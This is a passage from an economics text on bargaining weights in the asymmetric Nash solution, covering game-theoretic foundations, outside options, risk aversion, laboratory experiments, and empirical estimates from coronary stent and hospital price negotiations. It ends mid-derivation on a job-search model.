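In Anbarci and Sun's game, party 1 proposes a division. Party 2 replies with a counter-proposal and a probability p that the talks continue; otherwise they end with nothing for either. If they continue, party 1 chooses between the counter-proposal and its own proposal scaled down by the factor p^λ. With λ = 1, this is an earlier game by Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson, which leads to the symmetric solution. In general, Anbarci and Sun's game leads to the asymmetric solution for which λ = (1 − α)/α.

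For a weight of 0.7, λ is 3/7. If party 1 demands 80 of the 100 dollars, party 2's best reply is to offer 70 and continue with probability 0.73. Party 1 would accept the 70, because 0.73^(3/7) × 80 is also about 70. Party 1 expects only about 51 dollars, while party 2 expects about 22, more than the 20 it would get by agreeing at once. If party 1 demands 70 at the start, party 2 accepts. A small λ helps party 1 because party 2 must run a large risk of ending the talks to reduce party 1's demand a little.

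A much older account, by Zeuthen in 1930 and later Hicks, describes who gives way next without assuming a full equilibrium. Each party works out the greatest risk of breakdown it would accept to insist on its own offer rather than take the other's, and the party with the lower figure concedes. Suppose an item is worth nothing to the seller and 100 dollars to the buyer, the seller asks for 75 and the buyer offers 40. By insisting on 75, the seller could gain another 35 dollars but risks losing a certain 40, so the greatest risk it would accept is 35/75, or 0.47. The buyer's is 35/60, or 0.58, so the seller concedes. The party that concedes is always the one whose offer gives the smaller product of the two parties' gains (here 1,875 against 2,400), and the process leads to the symmetric Nash solution.

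In Dias and Vetschera (2019), *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, the parties expect a compromise between the two offers, and a more confident party expects it to be closer to its own. Say the seller expects to end up 80 per cent of the way from the buyer's offer to its own 75 dollars, a gain of 68, and the buyer expects to get only 40 per cent of the way from the seller's offer to its own, a gain of 39. The critical risks change to 0.41 for the seller and 0.36 for the buyer, so the buyer, whose risk is now lower, concedes. When utilities are concave, the process ends at the asymmetric Nash solution, with weights proportional to the parties' confidence. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so two parties with equally low confidence reach the same agreement as two with equally high confidence.

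Dias and Vetschera also simulated 100,000 negotiations with random utility functions that need not be concave. When one party's confidence was 0.95 and the other's 0.05, about 37 per cent of the negotiations did not reach the largest weighted product, compared with about 6 per cent when the levels were 0.95 and 0.65.

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, start from a regularity in perception. People notice a change in a weight or a sound only if it exceeds some fraction k of the original. Similarly, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan suppose, a bargainer who hopes for a certain gain will tolerate losing a fraction k of it. They assume that each party will accept losses exactly down to the division the other hopes for. This gives Rubinstein's indifference conditions with 1 − k in place of the discount factor, so for small tolerances party 1's weight is k₂/(k₁ +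 k₂). If party 1 tolerates losing 5 per cent and party 2 tolerates losing 10 per cent, party 1's share of the 100 dollars lies between about 65.5 and 69. As the tolerances shrink in the same ratio, this range narrows to 66.67. The derivation does not use the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But it assumes that people tolerate losing a fixed proportion of the utility they hope to gain, and the evidence for the law comes mainly from sensations such as weight and brightness. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan themselves note that applying it to prices requires caution.

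Weights can also come from the conflict that would follow if the talks failed. In Esteban and Sákovics, *Endogenous bargaining power*, two siblings must divide an inheritance of 10 euros. A lawsuit would waste 7 euros, leaving 2 for the first sibling, who has the more influential lawyer, and 1 for the second. Both can therefore agree to at least those amounts. They could still go to court over the other 7 euros, but the same reasoning applies to that sum, and so on until nothing is left to divide. If every lawsuit would favour the first sibling two to one, the first ends up with 6.67 euros and the second with 3.33. Nash's symmetric solution would give them 5.50 and 4.50, because it takes the outcome of the lawsuit as the disagreement point and divides the remaining 7 euros equally.

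### How much the games explain

Each of these accounts can produce any weight. The table shows what it takes for party 1 to have a weight of 2/3.

| Account | Condition for a weight of 2/3 |
|---|---|
| Rubinstein | Party 1's discount rate is half of party 2's |
| Britz and colleagues | Party 1 makes two thirds of the proposals in the long run |
| Carlsson | Party 1 gets one third of any unclaimed money |
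| Anbarci and Sun | The scaling factor is the square root of the probability that talks continue |
| Dias and Vetschera | Party 1 is twice as confident as party 2 |
| Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan | Party 1 tolerates half as large a proportional loss as party 2 |
| Esteban and Sákovics | Party 1 would get twice as much as party 2 from a conflict |

An economist therefore cannot tell from a two-to-one division whether the weaker party is less patient or makes fewer of the proposals. The cause matters because a cheap loan would help a party that is weak because it is impatient, but not one that is weak because the other side makes most of the proposals.

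In every case, the theorist has put an asymmetry into the rules or the parties' characteristics, and the game turns it into an exponent. This can still explain the exponent if we can observe the asymmetry before the parties agree. Discount rates are partly observable, and the rules of a parliament or a company may specify who can make proposals. It is much less clear what we could observe to learn λ in Anbarci and Sun's game. Rasmusen similarly derives an equal split from a game in which both sides choose how tough to be, and gets unequal splits by adding a parameter for bargaining strength. Even observable rules may need explaining, because a party that can insist on making most of the proposals may already be the stronger one.

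Kalai's theorem gives a pair of bargainers the same weight in every problem. The games improve on this because, if the weight comes from patience or proposal rights, we can predict when it should change, such as when a deadline makes a breakdown more likely or a new chair takes over the agenda.

These predictions depend on details of the procedure, some more than others. Mao (2015), in *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model with Deterministic Procedures*, extends Rubinstein's game to any fixed order of proposers and finds that each order has a single equilibrium, but that the order affects the result. If two equally patient parties repeat a cycle in which party 1 makes two offers and party 2 makes one, party 1's share approaches 2/3 as the offers speed up, instead of the 1/2 it approaches when they alternate. In Miettinen and Perea (2015), *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*,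 both sides can publicly commit themselves to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. With a common discount factor of 0.9, the party that proposes first gets 52.63 of 100 dollars in Rubinstein's game. With commitments, it gets 47.37 as the costs become negligible and the number of rounds grows. This reversal matters little for patient parties, because both amounts approach 50 as the discount factor approaches 1.

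A more serious difficulty arises when the parties have choices to make while they disagree, as a union and an employer do during a dispute. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) uses a game to determine what the parties earn in each period without an agreement. If the parties are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, including some with long and wasteful delays. It is also when the parties are patient that Rubinstein's game leads to the asymmetric Nash solution.

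If two people divide one dollar in whole cents, every division is an equilibrium of Rubinstein's game once their common discount factor exceeds 0.99. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, this happens when offers are less than about ten weeks apart. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues reply that the result depends on whether people distinguish amounts of money more finely than degrees of impatience, and they judge that people usually do. If that judgement is wrong, differences in patience do not determine the weight.

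## Bargaining power, disagreement payoffs, outside options and risk aversion

How two parties split a dollar depends on their bargaining weights, but also on what each gets while they disagree, what each could get by leaving for good, and how much each dislikes risk. A party can therefore get most of the dollar without having a high weight. In everyday use, "bargaining power" covers all of these factors, and we can't tell from a single agreement which of them produced it. To separate them, suppose that an employer and a worker can earn one dollar an hour together and must agree on the worker's share. Unless stated otherwise, both value money linearly.

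### An income during the dispute

Suppose the worker ends up with 70 cents. If neither side has any income while they disagree, the formula for dividing a transferable gain implies that she has a weight of 0.7. But perhaps her union pays her 40 cents an hour for as long as a dispute lasts. Equal weights then give her those 40 cents plus half of the remaining 60, which is also 70 cents. A weight of 0.6 and strike pay of 25 cents lead to the same wage. If the employer has no income during the dispute, any disagreement payoff d₁ below 0.7 fits the agreement, as long as the worker's weight is

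α = (0.7 − d₁)/(1 − d₁).

Changes in the disagreement payoffs are more informative. Ten more cents of strike pay guarantee the worker ten cents more but shrink the surplus by the same amount, and she loses her share, α, of that. Her wage therefore rises by 1 − α times the increase, which is 3 cents if α is 0.7 and 5 cents if α is 0.5. If the employer instead receives ten more cents during a dispute, her wage falls by α times the increase, which is 7 cents in the first case and 5 cents in the second.

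The higher a party's bargaining weight, the less its payoff depends on its own disagreement payoff and the more it depends on the other side's. If a union has a weight of 0.7, adding 10 cents to strike pay raises its payoff by 3 cents, while making a strike cost the employer an extra 10 cents raises it by 7 cents. With a weight of 0.2, the gains are 8 cents and 2 cents. The two gains always add up to 10 cents because the weights α and 1 − α add up to 1.

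### Another job

Strike pay lasts only as long as the dispute. An outside option is what a party can get by leaving the talks for good, such as a job with another firm. Suppose that the worker has no strike pay but could take a permanent job elsewhere at 30 cents. The 30 cents is her outside option, not her disagreement payoff. Treating it as her disagreement payoff would give her 65 cents at equal weights, or 80 cents if the outside offer were 60.

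Rubinstein's alternating-offers game leads to different wages. If both sides are equally patient and offers follow each other quickly, each gets 50 cents. Suppose either side can also leave after refusing an offer. A worker with an outside offer of 30 cents would rather keep bargaining for 50, so her threat to leave is not credible and her wage stays at 50 cents. If the outside offer is 60 cents, she would leave rather than accept 50, so the employer has to pay 60. It need not pay more, because at 60 cents she gains nothing by leaving. Game theorists call this the outside-option principle.

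Binmore and colleagues give the exact result in their 1989 survey for parties with a common discount factor δ. If δ is 0.9 and neither party has an outside option, the first proposer gets about 0.526 of the surplus and the other party 0.474. An outside option worth less than 0.474 changes nothing. If the party that responds first has an option worth 0.6, it gets exactly 0.6. If the first proposer has that option, it gets 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64, because the other party would get only 0.4 one period later and so accepts 0.36 now. The extra 0.04 disappears as the time between offers approaches zero. Neither party takes its outside option in equilibrium, even when the option determines the split.

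In Nash's formula, an outside option rules out some agreements but does not move the disagreement point. The parties choose the agreement with the largest weighted product among those that give each at least its outside option. A worker with a weight of 0.7 gets 70 cents with or without an outside offer of 60 cents. If a worker with that offer accepts exactly 60 cents, we learn only that her weight is at most 0.6.

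The principle applies to a party that *chooses* to leave. In the model where each refusal carries a small risk that the talks collapse, the worker may end up in the other job whether she wants to or not, and the 30 cents then count in full as a disagreement payoff. If delay is costly too, they count only in part. Suppose that both parties have the discount rate ρ, and that λ is again the expected number of collapses per year. If the other job is worth b to the worker when she takes it, the prospect of bargaining until the talks collapse is worth

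d₁ = λb/(λ + ρ)

to her now. With λ and ρ both at 0.05 and b at 30 cents, d₁ is 15 cents and her wage is 57.5 cents. If the talks have a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each day, her wage is almost 65 cents. The same job offer can therefore be worth anything from nothing to 15 cents on the wage, depending on how the talks might end.

Who may leave, and when, also matters. In the game above, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it at the table. Binmore and colleagues think this captures traditional face-to-face bargaining. They contrast it with a model by Shaked, who had in mind markets where people quickly strike binding deals by telephone. In Shaked's model, a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, so it can present the offer as final. Shaked found several equilibria, and the other party believes the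 threat to leave in only some of them.

*Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compared the two arrangements in the laboratory, calling them bazaars and high-tech markets. In theory, the first proposer should get much more in the high-tech market, because the responder's threat to delay has no force against someone who can end the talks. The results matched the theory once Sloof allowed for a sizeable group of participants who disliked unequal outcomes.

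Economists had often put outside options into Nash's formula as disagreement payoffs. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) call this treatment naive in *An outside option experiment*. They tested its predictions against the prediction that an outside option is irrelevant unless a bargainer would take it, and the second performed well in comparison. Deal-me-out, the rule that best fitted Navarro and Veszteg's hen experiment, is the same principle with equal weights. But the fallbacks in that experiment were disagreement payoffs, for which the theory uses Nash's formula, so people may apply deal-me-out more widely than the theory recommends.

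### Risk aversion

Now suppose that neither side has a fallback or an outside option, but the employer is a risk-averse owner whose utility is the square root of money. As with the risk-averse candidate country in the tariff example, the symmetric Nash solution gives the owner one third of the money and the worker two thirds. She would get the same share of any sum if both valued money linearly and her bargaining weight were 2/3, because in both cases the exponent on her money is twice the exponent on the owner's.

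Caution costs the owner money because, at an equal split, the owner would risk less than the worker to gain one more cent. With 50 cents each, the worker would accept up to about a 2 per cent risk of losing the deal, because one cent is a fiftieth of what she has. An extra cent raises the owner's utility by only about 1 per cent, so the owner would accept half that risk. When the worker gets 67 cents and the owner 33, each would accept a risk of about 1.5 per cent.

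The result holds for any utility function when the agreements themselves are free of risk. Measure the owner's utility u from the disagreement point, so that disagreement has a utility of 0. A more risk-averse owner has the utility k(u), where k is an increasing concave function with k(0) = 0. Such a curve flattens as it rises, so its slope at any point is at most the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point:

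k′(u) ≤ k(u)/u.

A small increase in money therefore raises k(u) by at most the same percentage as it raises u. The Nash solution balances the parties' percentage gains and losses, so it shifts in the worker's favour.

If the agreement itself involves risk, risk aversion can increase a bargainer's share rather than reduce it (Roth and Rothblum, 1982, *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*). Suppose two partners can share a dollar, but only if one of them, an investor, stakes another dollar of her own on a coin toss that either doubles it or loses it. If she values money linearly, the toss costs her nothing on average and the partners share the first dollar equally. If her utility is the square root of her total wealth, she needs at least 25 cents to take part, and the symmetric Nash solution gives her about 60. She gets about 10 cents more because her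 partner has to compensate her for bearing the risk.

How much a player loses by being risk-averse also depends on the bargaining procedure. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), two players each choose how tough to be. In the first example, each player's share is their toughness divided by the total, and the probability that the talks fail is one twelfth of the total. Two identical players who value money linearly choose a toughness of 3, so the talks fail half of the time and otherwise end in an equal split. The shares are equal because a player with a larger share has more to lose from a failure and therefore less reason to be tough. Rasmusen shows that a more risk-averse player gets less. If one player's utility in the example is instead the square root of money, that player gets about 41 cents of the dollar, compared with 33 under the Nash solution. An economist who ignored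 the risk aversion would estimate the opponent's bargaining weight at 0.59 in Rasmusen's game and 0.67 under the Nash solution.

### Four explanations of the same wage

We can't tell these causes apart from a single wage of 70 cents, but we often can from how the wage responds to a change in circumstances. The table shows four situations in which the worker gets 70 cents, and what she would get in each if the sum doubled to two dollars, or if it stayed at one dollar but the employer had an income of 20 cents during the dispute.

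| Why the worker gets 70 cents | The sum doubles | The employer gets 20 cents during a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Her weight is 0.7 | $1.40 | $0.56 |
| Equal weights, and she has strike pay of 40 cents | $1.20 | $0.60 |
| Equal weights, and she has an outside offer of 70 cents | $1.00 | $0.70 |
| Equal weights, and the employer's utility is money to the power 3/7 | $1.40 | $0.45 |

Giving the employer some income during the dispute distinguishes a high bargaining weight from a risk-averse opponent. A safe income helps a risk-averse employer more because it removes much of the fear of a breakdown, so the wage falls by 25 cents, compared with 14 cents when the worker has a high weight. Doubling the sum does not distinguish the two, because with utility functions of this form the relative value of different amounts is the same at every scale.

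Roth and Malouf's lottery tickets offer another way to distinguish bargaining power from risk aversion, because attitudes to risk don't affect how the tickets are divided. If the two sides divided 100 tickets for a single prize, a worker whose only advantage was the employer's risk aversion would get 50, while a worker with a bargaining weight of 0.7 would still get 70.

### Do people use their fallbacks?

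All of these comparisons assume that agreements respond to disagreement payoffs as Nash's formula predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position*, tested this with 176 people at the University of Aberdeen, who bargained in pairs over £10. Each person first spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers and earned 15 pence for each string. In the bargaining rounds, they received these earnings only if the pair failed to agree. One person in each pair had shorter strings to convert, so the earnings usually differed. The higher earner averaged about £4.30 and the other about £2.60. In 105 of the 440 pairings, one person had earned more than £5, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no agreement.

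Half of the participants then played Nash's demand game, making one demand each, and the other half had two minutes to exchange offers freely. Everyone knew both fallbacks.

If one person's fallback rises by a pound and the other's falls by a pound, the first person should get a full pound more. Anbarci and Feltovich point out that this prediction is the same at every weight, because the weight determines only how much of the pound comes from each change. The table shows the experimenters' estimates of how much of the pound people actually gained in the agreements they reached.

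| | Neither fallback above £5 | One fallback above £5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single demands | £0.25 | £0.72 |
| Free exchange of offers | £0.68 | £0.87 |

Only the estimate of £0.87 is statistically compatible with a full pound. The equal split seems to explain much of the shortfall. When neither fallback exceeded £5, 54 per cent of agreements in the demand game and 42 per cent in the free talks were equal splits, compared with 5 and 8 per cent when one did. An equal split is also a safe choice for people who cannot talk to each other. In the demand game, 38 per cent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 20 per cent in the free talks.

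Having earned their fallbacks seemed to make little difference to how participants bargained. In a similar 2013 experiment with randomly assigned fallbacks of between 5 and 45 per cent of the sum, Anbarci and Feltovich found about 40 per cent of the predicted response in the demand game and 60 per cent in free talks. They also review older experiments with similar results. Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the discount factor, the risk of a breakdown, the outside option, the right to leave and the choice of first proposer, and agreements and opening demands moved by 48 to 88 per cent of the predicted amount. In an experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer (1982), one person could have had about 80 per cent of the sum without an agreement, but many pairs still split it equally. The pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of the deal, which may have made people reluctant to press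 an advantage.

Neither unequal weights nor risk aversion can account for the weak response. The prediction does not depend on the weights. With risk aversion, according to Anbarci and Feltovich, the predicted response is still one pound if people's dislike of a given gamble does not change with their wealth, and at least one pound if their attitude to gambles over a fixed fraction of their wealth stays the same as their wealth changes.

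Deal-me-out alone fits the estimates no better. It predicts no response in the first column of the table and a response of a full pound in the second. The estimates lie between these predictions and those of Nash's formula, and are closer to Nash's formula when people can exchange offers.

The weak response of agreements to fallbacks can distort the bargaining weights that economists infer from those agreements. Suppose a person with a fallback of £4 and an opponent with a fallback of £1 split £10 equally. The person gains £1 of the £5 surplus, so the asymmetric Nash formula implies a weight of 0.2. If the two swap fallbacks and again split equally, the same person appears to have a weight of 0.8. A better fallback therefore appears to reduce a person's bargaining skill, even though the two people simply followed a norm of equal division.

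### Is anything left for the weight to measure?

Before 1950, economists tended to think that preferences alone did not determine the outcome of bargaining, which also depended on "bargaining ability". Binmore and colleagues call this notion vague, and note that even von Neumann and Morgenstern thought the outcome would depend on psychological properties that their theory did not model. Nash instead assumed that bargainers are fully rational and that nothing about their psychology matters beyond their preferences over agreements and lotteries.

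Nash's 1950 assumption of equal bargaining skill suggests that one bargainer could be more skilful than the other, but it is hard to see what the more skilful one could do. Bluffing is useless against someone who already knows your preferences, and a rational opponent ignores a threat that you would not carry out. Nor can you persuade the other person to want something else, because the theory takes preferences as fixed. By 1953 Nash no longer thought that bargaining ability had any place among fully rational players. If he is right, two people with the same preferences and fallbacks must get the same, and any difference between them that affects the outcome belongs in the description of the problem. The bargaining weight would then represent factors missing from that description.

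The economist Thomas Schelling objected to the idea of bargaining power because he thought that tactics decide the outcome and that words like "power" and "skill" misdescribe how they work. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argues that the advantage goes to the powerful if power means only that "negotiations are won by those who win", but that this is often false if power means intelligence, wealth or the ability to withstand losses. For example, a government that cannot collect its taxes may receive aid that a better-run one would be refused. Schelling concludes that weakness is often an advantage, because a party that cannot concede leaves the decision to the other side.

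Schelling's main example is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. The seller can now take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling finds the same tactic in real negotiations. Union leaders rouse their members to expect $2 an hour so that the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for $1.60. A government sends negotiators whose position is fixed by a law they cannot get changed in time.

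The tactic has limits. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 if it stands. If both sides can bind themselves, the first to do so wins, and if they do it at the same moment there is no sale. The ability to make a binding commitment depends on laws, institutions and reputations, and one party may have more of it than the other. A union that deals with many employers can say that a concession to one would hurt it in negotiations with the others, while an employer that deals with only one union cannot make this argument.

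Nash's theory can accommodate the bet without unequal weights. Suppose the seller would accept anything above $15,000 and the two must settle on one fixed price. Without the bet, the symmetric solution is $17,500. With it, every price above $16,000 leaves the buyer worse off than no sale, and among the remaining prices the product of the gains is largest at $16,000. The buyer gets $4,000 of the $5,000 surplus, so an economist who had not heard of the bet would infer a weight of 0.8. If the house were worth only $16,500 to the buyer, that weight would wrongly predict a price of $15,300. The price would be $15,750, because the symmetric solution is then below $16,000 and the bet doesn't matter. A commitment thus works like an outside option, by ruling out some agreements, and a fixed weight is a poor summary of its effect.

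Patience and the right to make proposals do produce an exponent in the games that model them. Nash's description of the problem leaves them out, because it includes only the possible agreements and the consequences of not agreeing. Two people can have identical preferences over lotteries but differ in how long they are willing to wait or how often they can make proposals. *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, a RAND paper, argues that the pure bargaining game without any moves, which Nash and others analysed, may not exist. If every real negotiation has some procedure, then equal weights are as much an assumption about that procedure as unequal weights are.

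The weight summarises the parts of the bargaining procedure that an economist has not modelled, which is the best reply to the objection that it has nothing left to measure. A complete model of the talks would make it redundant. Nash's point about rational players still holds, because they differ in their circumstances and not in their skill. The reply does not cover ordinary people with incomplete information, who may well differ in skill, though Navarro and Veszteg found little sign of it.

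Schelling's charge of circularity can also be answered, as long as the economist uses the weight to predict something new. An economist who infers a weight of 0.7 from a wage of 70 cents, and then uses that weight to explain the wage, has said only that the worker got 70 cents. But a weight of 0.7 also implies that strike pay of 20 cents would raise her wage to 76 cents, so the explanation would be wrong if her wage rose to 85 cents instead.

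For the same reason, the economist must not count an advantage twice. Suppose the worker's only advantage is her strike pay of 40 cents, which gives her a wage of 70 cents at equal weights. If the economist includes the strike pay as a disagreement payoff and also raises the worker's weight to 0.7 because strike pay strengthens her position, the predicted wage is 82 cents instead of 70.

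## Estimating and choosing the weight in practice

Some weight almost always fits a single observed agreement, provided that it benefits both parties and neither could gain more without a loss to the other. If the frontier is smooth at the agreement, its elasticity there, ε, equals α/(1 − α) under the asymmetric Nash solution, so party 1's weight is α = ε/(1 + ε). For example, if raising party 1's gain by 1 per cent would reduce party 2's gain by 3 per cent, party 1's weight is 3/4. The exceptions are agreements where one party could have gained a little more with practically no loss to the other, because the first party's weight would then have to be zero.

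Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan call the solution meaningless without some way of fixing the weights. Anbarci and Sun add that the theorems of Harsanyi and Selten and of Kalai amount to a description of all solutions that are individually rational and strongly Pareto optimal. This is right about any one agreement, but Kalai's theorem also requires the same weight in every problem, which excludes many solutions, including the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When two people divide 100 dollars, that solution splits the money equally, which implies a weight of 1/2 for the first person. If the second person may take at most 50 dollars, it gives the first person two-thirds of the money, which implies a weight of 2/3.

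Testing the theory thus requires at least two bargaining problems, such as the division of a dollar and Nash's barter. Suppose Bill and Jack value money linearly and split the dollar 70 cents to Bill and 30 to Jack. The theory then predicts that Bill gains 14 and Jack gains 4 in the barter. Gains of 12 and 5 would refute it. Gains of 14 and 4 would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the theory predicts them for any split that gives Bill between 64 and 77 cents.

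### From prices to weights

Outside the laboratory, an economist usually sees prices and has to work out the gains. Suppose a manufacturer can make a medical device for c dollars, and a hospital would be v dollars better off with a free device than with its next best choice. If both value money linearly and the manufacturer loses only the sale when talks fail, the price is

p = c + α(v − c),

where α is the manufacturer's weight. Suppose that v is $3,000 and the hospital pays $970. If the device costs $100 to make, the manufacturer's weight is 870/2,900 = 0.3. If it costs $500, the weight is only 0.19. If the economist has overlooked a substitute and v is really $2,000, the weight is 0.46 at the lower cost.

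Data from a second hospital can separate the weight from the cost. Suppose it values the device at $4,000 and pays $1,270. If the cost and the weight are the same for both hospitals, an extra $1,000 of value raises the price by $300, so the weight is 0.3 and the cost must be $100. The weight determines how fast prices rise with the buyer's valuation, and the cost then determines their level.

This calculation assumes a common weight across hospitals, which makes the theory testable. Without that assumption, any cost below $970 fits the two prices, with a different weight for each hospital. A third hospital can provide a test. If it values the device at $5,000, it should pay $1,570. A price of $1,900 would mean that the weights, the costs or the estimated valuations are wrong, but we couldn't tell which from the price alone.

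### Union wages

Svejnar (1986), in *Bargaining Power, Fear of Disagreement, and Wage Settlements*, estimated a bargaining model with data on twelve American companies and their unions from the mid-1950s to the late 1970s. The model treats bargaining power and the fear or cost of disagreement as separate influences on the wage, and lets outside circumstances affect the result. The settlements usually departed from the symmetric Nash solution and varied significantly with those circumstances. These results are evidence against equal weights and cast doubt on a weight that stays fixed while conditions change.

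Svejnar's results also bear on whether settlements are Pareto optimal. If a union and a firm agree only on a wage, and the firm then chooses how many workers to hire, it hires until the last worker adds just enough revenue to cover that wage. Both sides could do better with a slightly lower wage and more jobs, as long as the union values employment. Economists had traditionally expected wage-only agreements, but Svejnar found that an efficient agreement may better describe the outcome for many of the firms and unions he studied. An economist estimating a weight has to decide which kind of agreement to assume, since the asymmetric Nash solution applies to wages and jobs together only if the parties bargain over both.

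### Bargaining over many contracts at once

A hospital buys from several manufacturers and an insurer deals with several hospitals, so what either loses when one negotiation fails depends on its other contracts. Economists usually handle this with a model that Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky introduced in 1988. Each pair reaches its Nash solution, symmetric or asymmetric, taking every other pair's price as given, and in equilibrium no pair wants to change its own price. Economists call this "Nash-in-Nash" because it is a Nash equilibrium between Nash bargains.

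The employer in the earlier example earns 100 with two workers, 80 with either one and nothing alone. While bargaining with the first worker, the employer treats the second worker's wage, w₂, as settled. It keeps 100 − w₁ − w₂ with an agreement and 80 − w₂ without one, so the two divide a surplus of 20. If each worker has a weight of α, each earns 20α.

Critics object to the assumption that the second worker's wage would stay the same if talks with the first worker broke down. The employer would then earn nothing without the second worker, and if the two renegotiated with equal weights, each would get 40. Because the employer expects this, it has more to lose from a breakdown at the start. Each worker therefore gets 20, which leaves the employer with 60, also 20 more than its fallback of 40. Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel analysed this kind of renegotiation in 1996.

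The choice between the two assumptions strongly affects the estimated weight. If we observe each worker earning 20, the workers must have a weight of 1 under Nash-in-Nash, but a weight of 1/2 explains the same wage if contracts are renegotiated after a breakdown. The model also leaves out threats by groups, such as the two workers walking out together, and does not let the employer reconsider both contracts at once.

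Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee (2014), in *"Nash-in-Nash" Bargaining*, partly defend the Nash-in-Nash solution by extending Rubinstein's alternating-offers model to many buyers and sellers. They show that an equilibrium exists in which all the firms agree at prices close to the Nash-in-Nash prices, provided that offers follow each other quickly and certain conditions hold on what each firm adds to the others' profits. If agreement is immediate, prices can only approach the Nash-in-Nash prices as the time between offers shrinks. Ruling out other limits when agreement may be delayed requires stronger assumptions.

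The model also assumes complete information, so it predicts that every mutually beneficial deal goes through. Loertscher and Marx point out that real negotiations regularly break down, including in some retail and media markets. They think complete information may be a reasonable assumption for negotiations between insurers and hospitals, where the value of a deal may be well above its cost.

### Coronary stents

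A coronary stent is a small metal tube that doctors place in a blocked artery to keep it open. In *Price Discrimination and Bargaining*, Grennan (2011, published in 2013) used the prices and quantities of all the stents that 96 American hospitals bought between January 2004 and June 2007. Hospitals paid very different prices for the same product. In September 2005, one drug-coated model cost between $2,100 and $3,280.

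The estimation had three steps.

1. Estimate demand. Contracts fix a price for months, while doctors' preferences keep changing. When the parties agree on a new price, the change in how often doctors use the stent shows how much they care about price, and from this Grennan estimated what each stent was worth to each hospital.

2. Calculate each stent's added value, which is how much more the hospital and the manufacturer earn together with the contract than without it. Grennan used the Nash-in-Nash assumption that the hospital's other prices would stay the same. The calculation includes a correction for the slope of the frontier. A higher price leads doctors to use fewer of the stents, so each dollar the hospital loses brings the manufacturer less than a dollar.

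3. Separate cost from weight by comparing prices with added value. The manufacturer's cost is the part of the price that does not vary with added value, and its weight is the fraction of added value that it captures.

The estimated costs were $34 for an uncoated stent and $1,103 for a coated one. Over all 10,098 observations, the manufacturers' weight averaged 0.33 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.71. Grennan also calculated the costs that would explain the prices if manufacturers set them and hospitals had no bargaining weight. These averaged −$2,211 and −$2,481, which is impossible. This is strong evidence that hospitals have some weight, though its exact size depends on the costs. Grennan (2014) reports in *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage* that the manufacturers' average weight would be 0.43 if stents cost nothing to make, and 0.25 if their costs equaled the lowest prices in the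 data.

Differences in weights accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in prices across hospitals, and differences in added value for the rest. But the estimated weight also includes whatever the model of demand fails to explain, and Grennan accepts that it could in part be "a measure of our ignorance". For example, the model assumes that a hospital's administrators value stents as its doctors do. If the administrators care more about price, the hospital appears to have a higher weight. None of the hospitals' recorded characteristics, such as region, size and teaching status, had a meaningful effect on the weights.

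The data also suggest that a pair of bargainers does not keep the same weight over time. The identity of the manufacturer and hospital explained 65 per cent of the variation in the relative weights, and the other 35 per cent occurred within the same pairs over time. Some of the change within pairs was a trend in the hospitals' favour. Relative bargaining ability rose by about 11 per cent a year among the hospitals that got the worst deals, compared with 4 per cent among those that got the best. Grennan suggests that the weaker hospitals were learning.

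Predicting the weight of a pair that has never bargained is even harder. Giving each firm its own strength and taking the ratio of the two strengths explained only 29 per cent of the variation in weights. Most of the variation came from how particular firms dealt with each other and from changes over time.

### Hospital prices

Gowrisankaran, Nevo and Town (2015), in *Mergers When Prices Are Negotiated*, applied a similar model to insurers and hospitals in Northern Virginia. They used patients' choices among the hospitals in their insurer's network to estimate how much each hospital added to it. One insurer paid hospitals more than twice as much on average as another, and the model could explain the gap in two ways.

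If the weights differ, one insurer has a weight of 0.52 against the hospitals, another has 0.76 and the other two have 1. A weight of 1 means that hospitals earn only their reservation values from those two insurers. The other explanation keeps every weight at 0.5 and lets the cost of treating a patient depend on the insurer. The costs then have to differ by about $9,000 between some insurers, more than the estimated baseline cost of a patient at several of the hospitals.

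Gowrisankaran and colleagues preferred equal weights, partly because other research has found that hospital mergers raise prices, which could hardly happen if insurers already held hospitals to their reservation values. They also noted that models of industries usually assume equal patience on both sides, and that earlier estimates were closer to 0.5 than to 0 or 1. Their weight of 0.5 is partly a choice, because it rests on evidence from outside the negotiations they studied.

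The choice of weight matters for policy. With equal weights, the model predicts that a proposed merger between the area's largest hospital system and a smaller hospital would have raised the merged system's prices by 3.1 per cent. The researchers also varied the weight for a single insurer. With no weight for the insurer, the merger raised prices across the market by 18.3 per cent, but the prices implied an average treatment cost of −$278,000 per patient. With a weight of 0.9 for the insurer, the increase was only 0.05 per cent. Both extremes are implausible, but a wide range of weights between them is plausible.

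### A weight that makes hiring efficient

Economists sometimes choose a weight based on the outcome it leads to. In job-search models, the worker's weight affects the wage, which affects how many jobs firms advertise. An extra vacancy makes it easier for workers to find jobs and harder for other firms to fill theirs. A worker and a firm that have already met don't consider either effect when they bargain, so their agreement can be Pareto optimal for the two of them while the market has too many or too few vacancies.

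Suppose that u unemployed workers and v vacancies lead to m(u, v) hires. Each hire creates a surplus s, of which the worker gets the fraction α, and each vacancy costs k. Firms keep advertising until a vacancy just covers its cost:

(m/v) × (1 − α)s = k.

The total surplus net of vacancy costs, ms − kv, is largest when the last vacancy adds as much as it costs:

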